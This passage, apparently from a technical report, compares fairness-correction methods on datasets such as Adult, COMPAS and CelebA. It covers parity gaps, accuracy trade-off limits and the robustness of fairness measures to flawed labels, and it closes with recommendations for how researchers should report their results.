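The small number of unusual images was not the only cause of the large parity gaps. At the last step, 500 of the 50,000 training images broke the pattern. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues made 500 training images blue, half even and half odd, so that background and label were independent. The parity gap was then 24 points instead of 86 for the ordinary fully connected network, and 2 points instead of 70 for the demographic-parity adversary.

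The methods ranked differently on Adult. Reddy and colleagues used age as the protected attribute and varied the dependence between age and income by moving the boundaries between age groups, which also changed who belonged to each group. The hardest case compared people under 30 with everyone else, and the two groups' base rates differed by about 28 points. On the balanced test set, the parity gap was 22 points for the ordinary network, 17 for the single adversary, and only 2 for the method with one adversary for each label. That last method, which had been no better than ordinary training on the digits, also had the highest accuracy, at 80%. Part of its accuracy advantage probably came from its use of balanced error, since half of the people in the test set had high incomes, compared with a quarter in training.

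These results show how much each method relies on the protected attribute as a shortcut. Accuracy and demographic parity don't conflict on a balanced test set, so the results don't show how much enforcing parity would reduce accuracy in a population where the base rates really differ.

The results from Reddy and colleagues are also optimistic, because they report the best value that any setting achieved on the test data for each measure separately. The accuracy and the parity gap in one row may therefore come from different models. They chose this approach to show that bias remained even under favourable conditions.

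### How much rankings depend on the dataset

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) built FairGround, a much broader collection of 44 tabular datasets with 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute (some attributes combine two characteristics, such as sex and race). They ran seven corrections and an ordinary logistic regression on every combination, with five random splits of the data, producing 5,440 models.

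No method was consistently best. Learned Fair Representations, adversarial training and a method that searches over a grid of reweighted models often ranked well, but their positions varied considerably. Many corrections had almost no effect on a given dataset, changing a measure by no more than 0.01. Learned Fair Representations sometimes failed altogether, in some cases because it gave everyone the same label. Reddy and colleagues had dropped the adversarial method from their own study because it was too unstable.

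Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's results from the characteristics of the datasets. For the equalised-odds gap, the most important characteristic overall was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute. Base-rate differences were critical for some methods and negligible for others. For adversarial training, the share of yes-or-no and whole-number columns mattered more, which may be a side effect of how the researchers prepared the data. These importance scores don't show whether a characteristic helps or hurts a method, or whether it causes the difference in results.

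Testing on all 136 combinations takes a lot of computation, so Simson and colleagues selected smaller collections, one with five combinations, in which the corrections behave as differently as possible. A method that does well on all five has passed a harder test than one that does well on five similar datasets. The collection still has gaps, since nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

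Two results on nominally the same dataset may not be comparable. COMPAS has 5,050 defendants in *Where to Intervene?*, 5,278 in the benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, and 6,167 in the study by Chen and colleagues. *Where to Intervene?* found that corrections applied after training gave the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy, but it tested them on only four datasets and mainly studied training on artificial records that protect people's privacy.

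### Separating a poor method from an unavoidable cost

If a correction reduces accuracy by three percentage points, a comparison table can't show whether another method could have avoided the loss. Taufiq and colleagues address this by estimating the smallest parity gap that a given kind of model can achieve at each level of accuracy.

One way to trace this curve is to train many networks, each with a different weight λ on the fairness penalty. Another is to train a single network that takes λ as an extra input, using many values of λ during training. Changing λ afterwards moves this network along the curve. Training it took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 separate networks it replaced.

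The next step is to allow for chance. In one example, a single model gave two visibly different curves on two random samples of COMPAS, so a reader could have mistaken it for two methods of different quality. Taufiq and colleagues therefore use held-out data to calculate confidence intervals. The simplest version gives accuracy a 95% margin of

√( ln(40) / (2n) )

where n is the number of held-out cases. A tenth of COMPAS, about 620 people, gives a margin of 5.5 points, while a tenth of CelebA, about 20,000 images, gives one point.

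A single network can give us an upper limit on the curve. If we are confident that it is at least 82% accurate and has a parity gap of at most 6 points, then the smallest gap achievable at 82% accuracy is at most 6 points. If a published method has a gap of 10 points at that accuracy, at least 4 of those points are due to the method. This holds even if the network was badly trained, since a better one could only lower the limit.

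The lower limit shows how small the gap can probably get at a given accuracy. If it is 4 points at 82% accuracy, reducing the gap to 2 points will probably require giving up some accuracy. But this limit is less certain, because there might be a better model that no one has trained yet. Taufiq and colleagues train two further networks and lower the limit if either performs better than the first. They prove that the remaining error shrinks as the training data grow, but can't say how large it is on a particular dataset.

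Tests of the approach covered Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and the Jigsaw comments, with three fairness measures. The share of results above the upper limit was 45% for adversarial training, 35% for a correction applied after training, 21% for a method that turns the fairness condition into a series of weighted training problems, and 3% for a penalty on smoothed estimates of the group rates. Hardly any results fell below the lower limit.

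A parity gap near zero was much easier to achieve on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. On CelebA, the smallest achievable gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, while on Adult and COMPAS it rose gradually.

A result inside the limits may still be poor, with too little data to detect the problem. The limits also assume that the recorded labels are correct, and "unavoidable" means unavoidable only for this kind of model with these features.

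### Which measures survive biased data

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examine how wrong a fairness measure could be if the data have flaws of three known kinds.

- The recorded label differs from the outcome of interest, as rearrest differs from reoffending.
- Some people are missing from the data.
- The organisation's other decisions affect the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest, for example, makes that group more likely to default.

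All 14 common datasets examined had at least one of these flaws. The user sets a maximum size for each flaw, such as 5% of labels being wrong. A program then searches for the worst value of the measure consistent with the data. It needs only the protected attribute, the label and the prediction.

A small share of wrong labels can greatly change measures that use the label. Suppose a classifier finds 79 of the 113 recorded high earners among 1,000 women in Adult, a true-positive rate of 70%. If 5% of all labels in the dataset are wrong and all the errors are in women's records, about 153 of every 1,000 women are mislabeled. If all 153 are high earners recorded as low earners, and the classifier rejected them all, the true-positive rate is really 79 in 266, or 30%, while the women's selection rate, which does not depend on the labels, is unchanged.

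In tests with three kinds of classifier, demographic parity was the most robust measure, followed by gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates, then equalised odds, and finally measures based on precision. For an equalised-odds classifier on Adult, allowing for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people raised the worst-case gap to its maximum possible value.

That is a worst case, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging pattern. Knowledge about the data can narrow the range. For COMPAS, one might assume that everyone recorded as reoffending really did, so all the errors are undetected offences. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions, because an unrealistic assumption can make a result look more certain than it is.

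Wrong labels don't affect the measurement of demographic parity, but that is not a reason to prefer it as a goal. A classifier that rejects everyone has a parity gap of zero, and this too can be measured correctly with wrong labels. The measured gap could also be wrong if the dataset leaves out people whose selection rate would have been very different.

### What a result should state

Researchers who compare methods on data where labels correlate with protected attributes should report each group's base rate and the parity gap of the labels, which is the gap a perfect classifier would have. They should give both figures for the test data, and also for the training data if they resampled either set. They should also report the dataset version, any cut-off used to define the label, and any groups they merged.

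Each group's true-positive and false-positive rates show who gained and how, but these rates are less reliable when a cell contains few people. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of corrections for early-warning systems that outside vendors control, gives an interval for every group-level measure, calculated by resampling the test records 5,000 times. Its smallest group had 42 people, and a rate of 50% among 42 people has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. These intervals cover only chance variation in the test data, so a paper should also report how much the results vary when the researchers retrain the model.

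*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against declaring a model "fair" or "unfair" based on noisy estimates, and develops tests suited to small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends also reporting the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect. In CelebA's official test set, which has 180 blond men and about 2,500 blond women, that gap is roughly 9 percentage points for the true-positive rate, assuming rates near 80%. A smaller gap could exist there without being detected, and the 2026 paper advises treating such cases as unresolved.

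For the invented classifier in the report's first table, a full result could look like this, with approximate 95% margins.

| | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners, low earners in the test set | 300, 700 | 100, 900 | |
| Base rate | 30% | 10% | 20 ± 3 |
| Selection rate | 28% | 10% | 18 ± 3 |
| True-positive rate | 70% ± 5 | 55% ± 10 | 15 ± 11 |
| False-positive rate | 10% ± 2 | 5% ± 1 | 5 ± 3 |

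The sample is large enough to measure the parity gap fairly well, but the gap in true-positive rates could be anywhere from 4 to 26 points because only 100 of the women have high incomes. Readers can also use the cell counts and error rates to reconstruct all eight numbers in the original table and calculate unreported measures, such as precision.
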